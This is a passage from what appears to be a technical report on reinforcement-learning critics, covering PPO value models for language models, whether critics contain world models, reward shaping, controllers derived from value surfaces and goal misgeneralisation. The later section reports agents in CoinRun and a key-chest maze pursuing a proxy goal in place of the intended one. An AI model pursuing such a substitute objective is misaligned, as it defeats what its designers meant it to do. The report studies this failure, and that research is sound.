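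*Hista and Numca* (2026) reports a critic of this kind, trained on answers generated in advance while the language model stayed frozen. The critic's values fell back to the average result for each problem and gave no useful guidance about individual steps. The policy never changed, so a shifting training target cannot explain the failure.

### Flat curves and reversed advantages

Li and colleagues, whose work on flattened values in FrozenLake came up earlier, made the most detailed comparison of the critic's values with sampled values along individual answers. They took 64 answers from the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base and estimated the true value at 19 points in each by sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point, or about 156,000 to 311,000 in total. The sampled values often changed sharply from one point to the next, while most of the critic's changes were close to zero and some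 went in the wrong direction. The curves they print come from answers chosen for their large changes, but a plot of all pairs of neighbouring points shows the same pattern.

During training, the critic's average output over an answer became a better predictor of whether the answer was correct, and its output varied less within each answer. The improved prediction doesn't show that the critic could distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Each training batch contained eight answers to each of 64 problems, so the critic could have predicted correctness well from problem difficulty alone.

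A change in the wrong direction matters for training because it can shift credit to the wrong token. *TPPO* (2026) compares changes in the critic's value between fixed points in an answer with sampled changes, and notes that opposite signs reverse the order of the advantages. In the usual setting without discounting, the advantage estimate at a token can be the final result minus the critic's value there. Suppose the true value rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the answer is correct, which gives a final result of 1. The advantages should be 0.7 at the first point and 0.3 at the second. If the critic's values are 0.50 and 0.45, the estimates are 0.50 and 0.55, so PPO gives more credit to the later token.

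Li and colleagues reduced the flattening by training the critic at only three points, placed 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. The critic's squared error at the three points fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. The model's average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. The gain was smaller for a model twice the size, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

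Two suggested causes of the flattening are a penalty on variation within an answer and nearly identical updates from neighbouring tokens. Three randomly placed points gave an accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO, although this placement also applies the penalty at only three tokens. The position of the points therefore seems to matter more than their small number, which fits the second cause better.

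Another solution is to do without the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced its values with the average reward of nine sampled continuations and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The 7-billion-weight model matched ordinary PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, even though each update took up to twice as long. This supports the view that inaccurate values had hindered training.

### A critic that reads one hidden layer

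A critic can be smaller than the language model whose activations it reads. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small critic on the activations of a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. They kept the language model fixed. The agent was a separate small network that chose one internal feature of the language model to strengthen at each token, and the critic estimated whether the final output would earn a reward.

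They compared the critic's values for outputs that the intervention had corrected, made worse or left as they were:

| Task | Layer | What the critic's values showed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge questions) | 24 | Corrected and worsened answers were nearly indistinguishable |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | 5 | Clear separation, with higher values for corrected answers |
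| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 20 | Values climbed along the answer; right and wrong answers diverged from about 200 tokens |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 21 | Successful and unsuccessful outputs separated |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound harmful) | 12 | The pattern was inverted |

Cho and colleagues use these differences to decide what to improve. When the values don't separate good outcomes from bad ones, they blame the critic. When the values do separate them but results are still poor, they blame the choice of features. As expected from this diagnosis, changing the policy to select a wider range of features improved HarmBench by 4.2 percentage points and had no consistent benefit on MMLU or XSTest.

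The curves are harder to interpret as values. On GSM8K, the curve for right answers rose faster than the curve for wrong ones, which suggests that both rose. But an accurate critic's values should fall on average for answers that turn out wrong. Some of the rise could come from short answers dropping out of the average as they finish, so the comparison should use the same answers throughout. The tasks also used different layers, so a weak result on MMLU might be due to the layer rather than the task.

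Separation shows that a layer contains information about the eventual outcome, but not that the critic's value changes at the right token. One could test the timing by restarting the language model just before and just after the 200-token mark, with the feature-choosing agent still active, and comparing the success rates with the critic's curve.

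## What the critic encodes and whether it amounts to a model of the physics

A critic can match real returns and follow the rules of a game in thousands of edited states without necessarily having learned how its world works. Naderi and colleagues conclude that their Crafter critic has learned this, and they describe it as containing an "implicit world model". They say that a world model lets an agent predict the future from past inputs, and that a critic has to develop one to be effective.

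Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. It therefore helps to split the conclusion into separate claims.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Pendulum example |
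|---|---|---|
| The critic's output varies as the physics says | Agreement with a reference surface or with real returns, and correct reactions to edited states | The value drops at the slow edge of the band |
| The hidden layers carry physical quantities | A simple formula that reads the quantity from the activations, and a matching change in the output when someone alters it there | The rod's energy |
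| The critic contains something from which next states could be predicted | A procedure that takes the critic and returns next states, checked against the simulator | The angle and velocity 0.05 seconds later |

The Crafter tests compare the critic's outputs, so they support the claim about outputs. Naderi and colleagues draw a conclusion about predicting the future, which needs different evidence.

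For hidden layers, researchers usually fit a probe, a small regression that predicts a known quantity from the activations. A successful probe proves little for the pendulum, because the three input numbers fix the state. Any layer that keeps different states apart therefore also contains enough information to determine the energy, even in an untrained network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also note in *General agents contain world models* that when people supply the labels for a probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. A more convincing test is to shift the activations in the direction the probe associates with more energy and check whether the value changes as it would for a faster rod.

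Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for an approximation of the transition probabilities, the chance of each next state given the current state and action, so a good description of the current state doesn't qualify.

### The argument from a correct surface to a model

The argument that a correct surface reveals a model of the physics has four premises:

1. The critic's values are close to the true ones. The Monte Carlo check can establish this for the states it covers.
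2. The true values depend on how the pendulum moves. They do, but they also depend on the reward, the discount factor and the policy.
3. A network can match the true values only by learning how the pendulum moves. A lookup table is a counterexample.
4. Anything that gives the right values could also predict next states. This is false as well, because different physics can produce the same values.

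### A table can hold a perfect surface

Value iteration on the pendulum grid produces a table of 10,201 numbers. Because this table is the reference surface, it matches that surface exactly and passes any edit test whose states lie on the grid. But the equations of motion are in the program that computed the numbers, not in the table. The entries stay the same if gravity changes, and the table contains no rule for recomputing a deleted entry. TD learning could fill a similar table from experience without anyone writing down an equation.

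A network may have enough parameters to act like a table. The network that Han and Yang fitted to their pendulum surface has three inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, giving it 41,201 parameters, about four times as many as the table has entries.

Testing whether a critic generalises requires states or settings withheld from training. Withholding random grid points is not enough, because each missing point has neighbours on all sides, and averaging them gives nearly the right value almost everywhere. The withheld region has to be wide enough that simple interpolation gives a clearly different answer from the physics.

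The objection is weaker for the Crafter critic. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so the critic must have generalised across maps. But the rules were the same on every map, so the tests don't show what the critic would do if a rule changed.

### Different physics can give the same values

A critic can give a state's exact value without encoding anything that distinguishes a certain outcome from a gamble. For example, a state that gives no immediate reward has a value of 0.5γ if it always leads to a state worth 0.5, and the same value if it leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.

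The pendulum's optimal value function gives every state the same value as its mirror image. If the rod instead jumped, at every step, to the mirror image of the state it should have reached, each next state would have the same value as before, and the Bellman equation would have the same solution. Even a perfect value function therefore doesn't determine which side the rod will be on a twentieth of a second from now.

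More generally, when nothing is random, the Bellman equation determines only the height of the next state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V^{\pi}(s_t) - r_t}{\gamma}$$

The next state could be anywhere on the contour line at that height.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general definition. A model consists of rewards r and transition probabilities p. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if, for every policy π and function v in those sets, both models give the same result for

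$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\right]$$

in every state s. Adding policies or functions to the sets can only reduce the number of equivalent models. Suppose a second reward makes the three possible next states in the first example worth 0.2, 1 and 0 instead of 0.5, 1 and 0. The certain outcome is now worth 0.2γ and the gamble still 0.5γ, so this second value function separates the two worlds. If the sets are rich enough, only the true model remains.

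One value function is far from enough to determine the pendulum's transition probabilities. With 10,201 states and 21 torques, the grid has about 2.19 billion free transition probabilities, while the value function of one policy gives only one equation per state, or 10,201 in total. If nothing is random, each state and torque needs only a next angle and a next velocity, but that still leaves 428,442 unknowns.

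Someone who knows the pendulum's equation of motion except for the strength of gravity could probably estimate that strength from the surface. But most of the model would then come from the person reading the plot.

A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), considers only functions that are the true values of some policy. It shows that more than one model usually matches the value functions of all policies. One reason is that part of the state may never affect the value. If a lamp flickers beside the pendulum, a model can make it flicker in any pattern and still get every value right. The paper also proves that an optimal policy for any of these models is optimal in the real environment. An agent can therefore do as well as possible without a complete model, and training on reward alone does not push it to learn the rest.

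### The same physics can give different surfaces

The reward can reshape the surface without any change in the physics or in the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a way of adding rewards called potential-based shaping. A designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

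$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the return from the start changes by

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where s_T is the final state. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that doesn't depend on the actions. Every value falls by the state's potential, for any policy. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the action values fall by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same.

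In a small example with γ = 0.9, the agent can move from state A to B or C, earning nothing for the move. It then stays there forever, earning 1 per step in B or 0.5 per step in C.

| State | Original value | Potential Φ | Value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | −4 | 9 |

After shaping, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, and moving from A to C earns 0.9 × (−4) − 2 = −5.6. Staying in B earns 0.2 per step, which gives B a value of 2, and staying in C earns 0.9 per step, which gives C a value of 9. From A, going to B is therefore worth 5.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 7, and going to C is worth −5.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 2.5. B is still the better choice by 4.5, the same margin as before shaping. But C now has the highest value on the plot, so a viewer would probably expect the agent to go there.

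A designer could even choose the optimal value function as the potential. Every optimal value then becomes zero, so the surface is flat, although the physics and the best policy do not change. All the information about which action is best is now in the reward.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the equivalent potential as c/(γ − 1), which is −1,000 for c = 10 and γ = 0.99. This matches the earlier result that adding 10 to every reward raises the pendulum's whole surface by 1,000. In tasks that end, the potential must be zero in the final states. Otherwise, a leftover term that depends on where and when the episode ends can change the best policy.

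Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) that shaping a Q-learning agent's reward with a potential Φ has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the agent's initial action values. Two agents can therefore make the same choices throughout training while their action values differ by Φ(s) in every state s.

A surface can still be useful as evidence, because the person reading it usually knows the reward and can compute a reference surface for it. But a hill or a ridge can't be attributed to the physics until that person has worked out what the reward contributes.

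### What studies of hidden layers have found

A correct surface doesn't require a model, but training might produce one anyway. The best evidence for this comes from the hidden layers.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share their early layers with agents that have two separate networks. The agents played Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. For each network, the researchers measured the mutual information between the activations and four other quantities. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The table shows the change relative to the shared network:

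| Information about | Separate critic | Separate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | +35% | −20% |
| The return that follows the state | +41% | +37% |
| Which states come one after the other | +324% | −96% |
| Which action the agent took between two states | −48% | +23% |

Garcin and colleagues conclude that a separate critic specialises in value and dynamics. The 324% figure shows that the critic's activations at one step are informative about its activations at the next. But a layer can score highly on this measure without encoding any physics. If a layer stored only the number of the current level, and there were 200 equally common levels, its activations at one step would determine those at the next, for a score of 7.6 bits. A layer that stored only the value would also score well, because the Bellman equation ties each value to the next, which Garcin and colleagues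 themselves give as a reason to expect a high score.

The 48% fall matters more for the claim about next states, because a model has to connect an action with the change it causes to predict what a torque will do. The separate critic's layers carry less information about that connection than the shared layers do.

In an invented assembly-line example from the same study, an agent inspects parts and must accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. Under the best policy, every part earns the same reward, so the value depends only on how many parts remain. With five parts left and a reward of 1 each, the undiscounted value is 5 whether the current part is good or defective. The most compact representation for a perfect critic therefore omits whether the part is defective, which is the information the actor needs to choose an action.

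The figures may also partly reflect the training data. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, and agents with a separate critic collected observations that were themselves more informative about the return. The study covers PPO and two related methods, so its results may not hold for Q-learning.

Another experiment, in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021), trained hidden layers to predict the consequences of actions and then checked whether they supported accurate values. The agent moved at random in a 7-by-7 grid surrounded by walls, with a reward of 1 for reaching a cell in the top row. The early layers learned only to predict whether certain sequences of moves would bump into a wall. A small value network then learned from the output of these layers, which stayed fixed.

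With predictions one move ahead, the network could tell apart the four corners, the four edges and the interior, but no more. The error in the values fell as the predictions reached further ahead, and it was zero at three moves. The geometry explains this number. Three moves to the left reveal whether the agent is in the first, second or third column, and three moves to the right do the same for the last three. The fourth column is the only one from which neither sequence hits a wall. The same holds for the rows, so three moves are enough to identify all 49 cells:

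| Moves ahead | Cells the predictions can tell apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 groups |
| 2 | 25 groups |
| 3 | All 49 cells |

Knowing what actions do was therefore enough to produce a perfect value function here. The argument that the critic contains a model depends on the converse, that accurate values require this knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish that, and once the layers distinguish all 49 cells, the value network may just store one number for each.

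One of the comparisons even counts against the reverse inference. Zheng and colleagues also trained the early layers to predict a discounted sum of future bumps, which is a value function with bumps as the reward. The resulting surface for the real reward was symmetric, although the true one is not, since the goal is on one side. Training on one value function had made it hard to distinguish cells that matter for another. (An untrained network did badly too, so the information may have been present but difficult to read.)

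In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents in a 15-by-15 maze, froze the early layers, and trained new later layers to reach a different goal. The walls stayed in the same places, so a layer that contained a usable model of the maze should have helped. With ordinary ReLU units and no extra prediction tasks, agents with frozen layers did worse than agents that started from scratch. Adding well-chosen prediction tasks or using a sparser type of unit reversed this result. The layers that transferred best also tended to give similar activations to states that follow one another. Some value networks therefore learn features that reflect the maze itself, but learning accurate values for one goal doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such features.

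### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues prove that certain agents must contain a model of their environment. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as the state. A goal may have several parts, such as reaching one state and then another, and it may offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal with up to n parts must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. In that case, one can work out every transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

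$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals and records which option it chooses. For example, the options might be that an action leads to a certain state at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or that it does so more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. Varying the threshold and noting where the choice switches gives an estimate of P, the probability that the action leads to that state. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals with 10 parts, 0.075 for 100 parts and 0.024 for 1,000.

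Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method for recovering the probabilities from the policy, using a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. But Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

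The agents in this report's two main examples don't meet the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | PPO agent for the pendulum | PPO agent for Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of states | No, though a grid comes close | Yes |
| Every state reachable from every other | Probably | No, since death ends the episode |
| The agent observes the whole state | Yes | No, it sees only part of the map |
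| The policy accepts goals as input | No | No |
| Success across many goals with several parts | No, it has one task | No, it has one reward function |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the condition on observation, but it too concerns general agents. The theorem also concerns extracting a model from a policy, whereas a critic takes no goal and outputs a single number. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model in a critic trained for one task, although such a critic could still contain one, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

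A critic that estimated action values for many goals would be a better candidate for a model of the physics. Each goal would add another value function, and value equivalence implies that enough value functions determine the transition probabilities.

### A test on the pendulum

For the pendulum, one can test whether the critic has learned a relation that holds beyond its training data by making gravity an input:

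1. Compute reference surfaces by value iteration for gravities of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.
2. Train a critic on these surfaces, with gravity as a fourth input.
3. Run the critic with gravity set to 15, which it never saw in training.
4. Find the speed at which the value rises most steeply for a rod at the horizontal. This is the slow edge of the band.
5. Compare it with the prediction from the energy formula and with a reference surface computed for gravity 15.

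The free curve becomes ω² = 3g(1 − cos θ), and the same accounting for the motor as before gives the slow edge. At the horizontal, the speeds are:

| Gravity | Free curve | Slow edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.87 rad/s | 1.13 rad/s |
| 7.5 | 4.74 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 5.48 | 3.69 |
| 15 | 6.71 | 5.27 |

The slow edge is a useful test because simple extrapolation predicts it poorly. A straight line through the values for 5 and 10 gives 6.25 at gravity 15, and a parabola through the values for 5, 7.5 and 10 gives 4.44. Both miss by at least five grid cells. The crest of the surface is a weaker test because it runs near the free curve, which a parabola misses by only about one cell. Testing at a withheld gravity between 5 and 10 would be weaker still, since almost any smooth fit would come close.

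The critic can respond to a change in gravity only if gravity is one of its inputs. Otherwise, it must give the same value for the same angle and velocity when gravity changes in the simulator, whatever it has learned.

Training on reference surfaces also excludes the policy from the test. A critic trained alongside an actor should be compared with that actor's own returns at gravity 15, which won't have the predicted edge if the actor can't swing the rod up.

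An ordinary network may well fail, because ReLU units eventually extrapolate in straight lines. To show that the test is passable, one can train a second network with the energy surplus as an extra input:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 - 1.5\,g\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This surplus is zero on the free curve at any gravity. At the horizontal, the slow edge lies at a surplus of −6.9 for gravity 5, −8.2 for gravity 10 and −8.6 for gravity 15, so the network would have much less to extrapolate. If an ordinary critic passes from several random starting points, fitting a probe for this surplus at gravities 5 to 10 and testing it at 15 would show whether the critic's hidden layers compute something like it.

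Withholding a region of states is easier but less decisive. One could remove all states with the rod between 45 and 135 degrees from upright, on both sides so that mirror symmetry can't supply the missing values. But a straight line across the gap puts the slow edge for a horizontal rod at 3.19 rad/s, only three cells from the true 3.69, and a slightly curved line would come closer. TD learning also makes this test harder to interpret, because the targets for states that lead into the gap depend on the critic's own estimates inside it.

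Passing either test would not show that anyone could predict next states from the critic, since many states have the same energy surplus. One could test for this by training action-value critics on the same pendulum for three different rewards, at least one of which favours one side. For a given state and torque, each critic implies the next state's value under its own reward, which places that state on a contour line of that critic's value surface. The critics would have to be very accurate, because a typical step changes the value by only about 5 under the original reward. If the three contour lines cross within a cell or two of the simulator's next state, the critics together contain a model of the motion, even if none of them does alone.

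## What the surface says about the policy

A critic can help choose good actions without containing a model of the motion, as long as something else supplies one. The surface alone does not determine what an agent should do next, and it is an even poorer guide to what a separately trained actor will do.

### From values to actions

The one-step rule tries each action, adds its reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to, and picks the action with the largest total:

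$$a^{*}(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. If the outcome is random, the rule averages over the possible next states. The surface gives only V(s′), so the reward and the next state have to come from a simulator, the equations of motion or a learned model. Moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value can be a mistake. In the earlier shaping example, C had the highest value on the plot, but B was the better destination because the move to B earned a much larger reward. A Q-learning agent needs no simulator to choose an action, since its network outputs a value for each one.

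For the pendulum, torque acts on the angular velocity, and over a short step it hardly changes the angle. The best torque therefore depends only on the slope of the surface along the velocity axis. In the HJB equation, the terms that contain the torque are −0.02u² + 3u ∂V/∂ω, and their sum is largest at

$$u^{*} = 75\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\omega}, \qquad \text{limited to } -2 \le u^{*} \le 2$$

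A slope of only 0.027 is enough to make full torque the best action. The surface rises and falls by hundreds over a velocity range of 16 rad/s, so full torque in one direction or the other is best almost everywhere. The sign of the slope therefore matters far more than its size.

This gives a simple way to read the bands on the plot. When a rod 45 degrees from upright is rising at 2 rad/s, a little more speed increases the value, so the motor should push. At 4 rad/s, a little more speed lowers the value, so the motor should brake. The torque changes direction at the crest between these two speeds.

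### How well derived controllers perform

Lutter and colleagues built controllers this way from the value functions they learned by value iteration. They gave torque a penalty that grows steeply near the limit, which turns the rule into a smooth curve:

$$u^{*} = \frac{2\,u_{\max}}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{w}{\beta}\right)$$

For the pendulum, w is the velocity slope multiplied by the acceleration that one unit of torque produces, and β is 0.5. The torque is half its maximum at w = β and 94% of it at w = 10β.

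They tested the controllers on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a Furuta pendulum, in which the rod hangs from the end of a rotating arm. Each run started with the rod hanging and usually lasted 15 seconds. It counted as a success if the rod stayed within 5 degrees of upright for the last second. The table gives the average reward and the success rate over 100 simulated or 15 real runs. The last column shows whichever of 12 actor-critic baselines had the highest average reward:

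| System | Values learned on a fixed set of states | Values learned on states the policy visited | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | −30.5 (100%) | −31.1 (100%) | −30.6 (100%) |
| Simulated cart-pole | −24.2 (100%) | −24.9 (100%) | −24.2 (100%) |
| Simulated Furuta pendulum | −27.7 (100%) | −40.1 (100%) | −28.1 (100%) |
| Real cart-pole | −143.7 (73%) | −101.1 (100%) | −143.8 (40%) |
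| Real Furuta pendulum | −82.1 (100%) | −1,009.9 (0%) | −80.6 (100%) |

In simulation, where the equations were right, a controller derived from the surface did as well as the best trained actor. On the real cart-pole, the first controller failed in 4 of 15 runs. Lutter and colleagues attribute the failures to play in the cart's drive, which left the applied force too weak. The value function was the same as in simulation, but the assumed link between an action and the next state was wrong.

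The simulated cart-pole also shows that average return is a poor guide to behaviour. The first controller and the best baseline both scored −24.2 but moved the system in very different ways.

### Accurate values and good actions

A critic can have large errors and still lead to the right action, or tiny errors and lead to the wrong one. Suppose two actions earn the same reward and lead to different states:

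| | First next state | Second next state | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10.0 | 9.8 | First |
| Critic that is 100 too high everywhere | 110.0 | 109.8 | First |
| Critic with errors of −0.2 and +0.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 | Second |

The effect of an error on the policy depends on its size relative to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. As with TD errors, an offset no longer cancels when one of the actions ends the episode. The critic that is 100 too high would put the value of continuing to the second state at about 109, above the reward of 10 for finishing.

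Choosing the wrong action in the table lowers the return by only about 0.2, but the loss can be much larger if the agent repeats the mistake. Suppose an agent next to a goal can step onto it for a reward of 10 or wait where it is, with γ = 0.99. The state is worth 10. If the critic outputs 10.2, waiting appears to be worth 0.99 × 10.2 = 10.1, so an agent following the one-step rule waits at every step and never collects the 10. In general, if no value is wrong by more than ε, following the one-step rule can lower the return by up to 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. For ε = 0.2, that is 39.6.

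The pendulum's action gaps are small too. Applying full torque in one direction rather than the other changes the next velocity by 0.6 rad/s. Where the surface's slope with respect to velocity is 1, that changes the next value by about 0.6, on a surface whose heights run into the hundreds. A shorter time step shrinks this difference further but hardly changes the values themselves.

Using the slope directly makes the choice more fragile. A ripple of 0.1 × sin(50ω) on an otherwise perfect surface changes no value by more than 0.1, but it can change the slope by as much as 5, which is enough to reverse the torque in many places. Comparing the values after a full step in each direction would still give the right answer where the true slope is 1, because the ripple can change that comparison by at most 0.2. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) makes the related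 point that when an actor learns from the critic's slope with respect to the action, a small TD error doesn't guarantee that the critic will guide it well. The paper's method therefore also trains the critic to match the slopes.

### Why an actor need not follow its critic

A PPO actor never applies the one-step rule, because the critic affects it only through the advantage estimates used in training. These estimates are noisy. If they have a standard deviation of 5, the actor must try an action 625 times in similar states to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.2. An actor may therefore never learn to prefer an action that is better by 0.2, even if the critic's values are correct. PPO's usual objective, as Garcin and colleagues describe it, also includes a bonus for keeping the actor's choice of actions random.

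Even if the critic is perfect, the value surface can show how the actor could improve rather than what it does. The critic estimates the value of the current policy, and applying the one-step rule to those values usually gives a better policy. In the five-by-five grid from the start of the report, the agent moves at random, but an agent that applied the one-step rule to the same value function would head for the cell that gives a reward of 10.

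Text generation provides some evidence that critics contain useful information their actors don't use. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023) kept the critic after PPO training and used it to guide a search over possible continuations. The paper reports a large improvement over the PPO policy alone on four tasks, as judged by people or automatic measures. The search also uses extra computation, so some of the gain may not come from information the actor had missed.

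The critic may also lag behind the current policy because its training data comes from earlier versions. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic for language models and finds that the conventional kind loses more accuracy on problems unlike its training data. The paper suggests that the conventional critic's feedback therefore gets worse as the policy moves away from its starting point.

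A critic can predict its training target correctly and still give misleading advantages. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) considers an agent that trains in several environments with a critic whose input doesn't identify the environment, so the critic learns the average value across them. Suppose the two actions in a state are worth 1.0 and 0.8 in an easy environment, and 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If all four cases are equally common, the critic outputs 0.5. The worse action in the easy environment then has an advantage of +0.3, and the better action in the hard one has −0.3. This offset is the same for both actions in an environment, so it largely cancels over enough samples, but it adds noise to every update. Including the environment's identity in the critic's input removes the offset.

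Outside the training data, nothing ties the two networks together at all.

### When the goal moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared an actor and its critic on CoinRun. They trained PPO agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

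The critic was run on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A map of the output's sensitivity to each pixel highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

Both networks had therefore learned a substitute for the coin, and the next experiment tested whether they had learned the same one. The researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's output peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The actor steered the agent straight through the wall and kept it moving right in all 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

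The evidence for a conflict between the actor and the critic is weaker than it first appears. The argument is that an actor consistent with the critic would stay at the wall, but a high value predicts future reward, and collecting that reward may require leaving the state. In training, the best action just left of the wall was to move right onto the coin. With that reward included, the one-step rule would have chosen the same action as the actor. The agent's behaviour beyond the wall is better evidence, since it kept going right when it could have returned to higher-value states. But training had included no states beyond the wall, so both networks were extrapolating.

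The experiment shows that one cannot infer where the actor will go from where the critic assigns the highest value. Langosco and colleagues add that such differences between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

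Testing for a substitute goal requires situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent earns a reward for opening chests and uses up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar task and separates its levels by whether the two goals lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that wants only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours for keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

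If keys are scarce, a critic's value estimate should rise when the agent picks one up, because each key leads to a chest. That rise doesn't show whether the critic has learned what keys are for, so we also need to check whether the value still rises when the agent already has more keys than there are chests.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested behaviour on a larger scale by training 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Most agents were trained on one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were fairly consistent,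 although they had never been trained to choose between such objects. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

These scores offer a good way to compare an actor with its critic. One could put each object alone at the same place in the same maze, record the critic's output, and check whether the agent chooses the objects with higher values. If it doesn't, the critic would be a poor guide to the agent's preferences, even where those preferences are consistent.

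### Attributing behaviour, performance and value

Attributing the value to features has the same problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three questions about an agent: how it chooses actions (behaviour), what return those actions produce (performance), and what return one would predict from the state (value estimation). For each question, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the answer when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

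In one example, a car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and shows a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of -1 and reaching the destination gives 10, so the states at the first and second junctions have values of 8 and 9. The other route from the first junction is as long as the one on the sign.

With neither feature known, the best prediction of the value is the average, 8.5. Either feature alone identifies the first junction and lowers the prediction to 8. The feature revealed first therefore contributes −0.5 and the second contributes 0, which averages to −0.25 for each. The same calculation gives the other entries:

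| Question | Each feature at the first junction | Each feature at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Performance: return earned | 0 | +2.5 |
| Value estimation: return predicted | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the direction on the sign makes the right turn more likely, has no effect on the return, and lowers the predicted value. This negative effect only means that the car is still far away, so it is not a reason against turning right.

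In tic-tac-toe, an optimal agent playing a perfect opponent always draws, so every state it meets has the same value and every square gets a value attribution of zero. Yet in one of these states the agent must block the opponent or lose. The performance attribution correctly picks out the opponent's marks. The one-step rule could also find the block, because the other moves lead to states with lower values. The value attribution misses the need to block because it compares only states that the agent visits.

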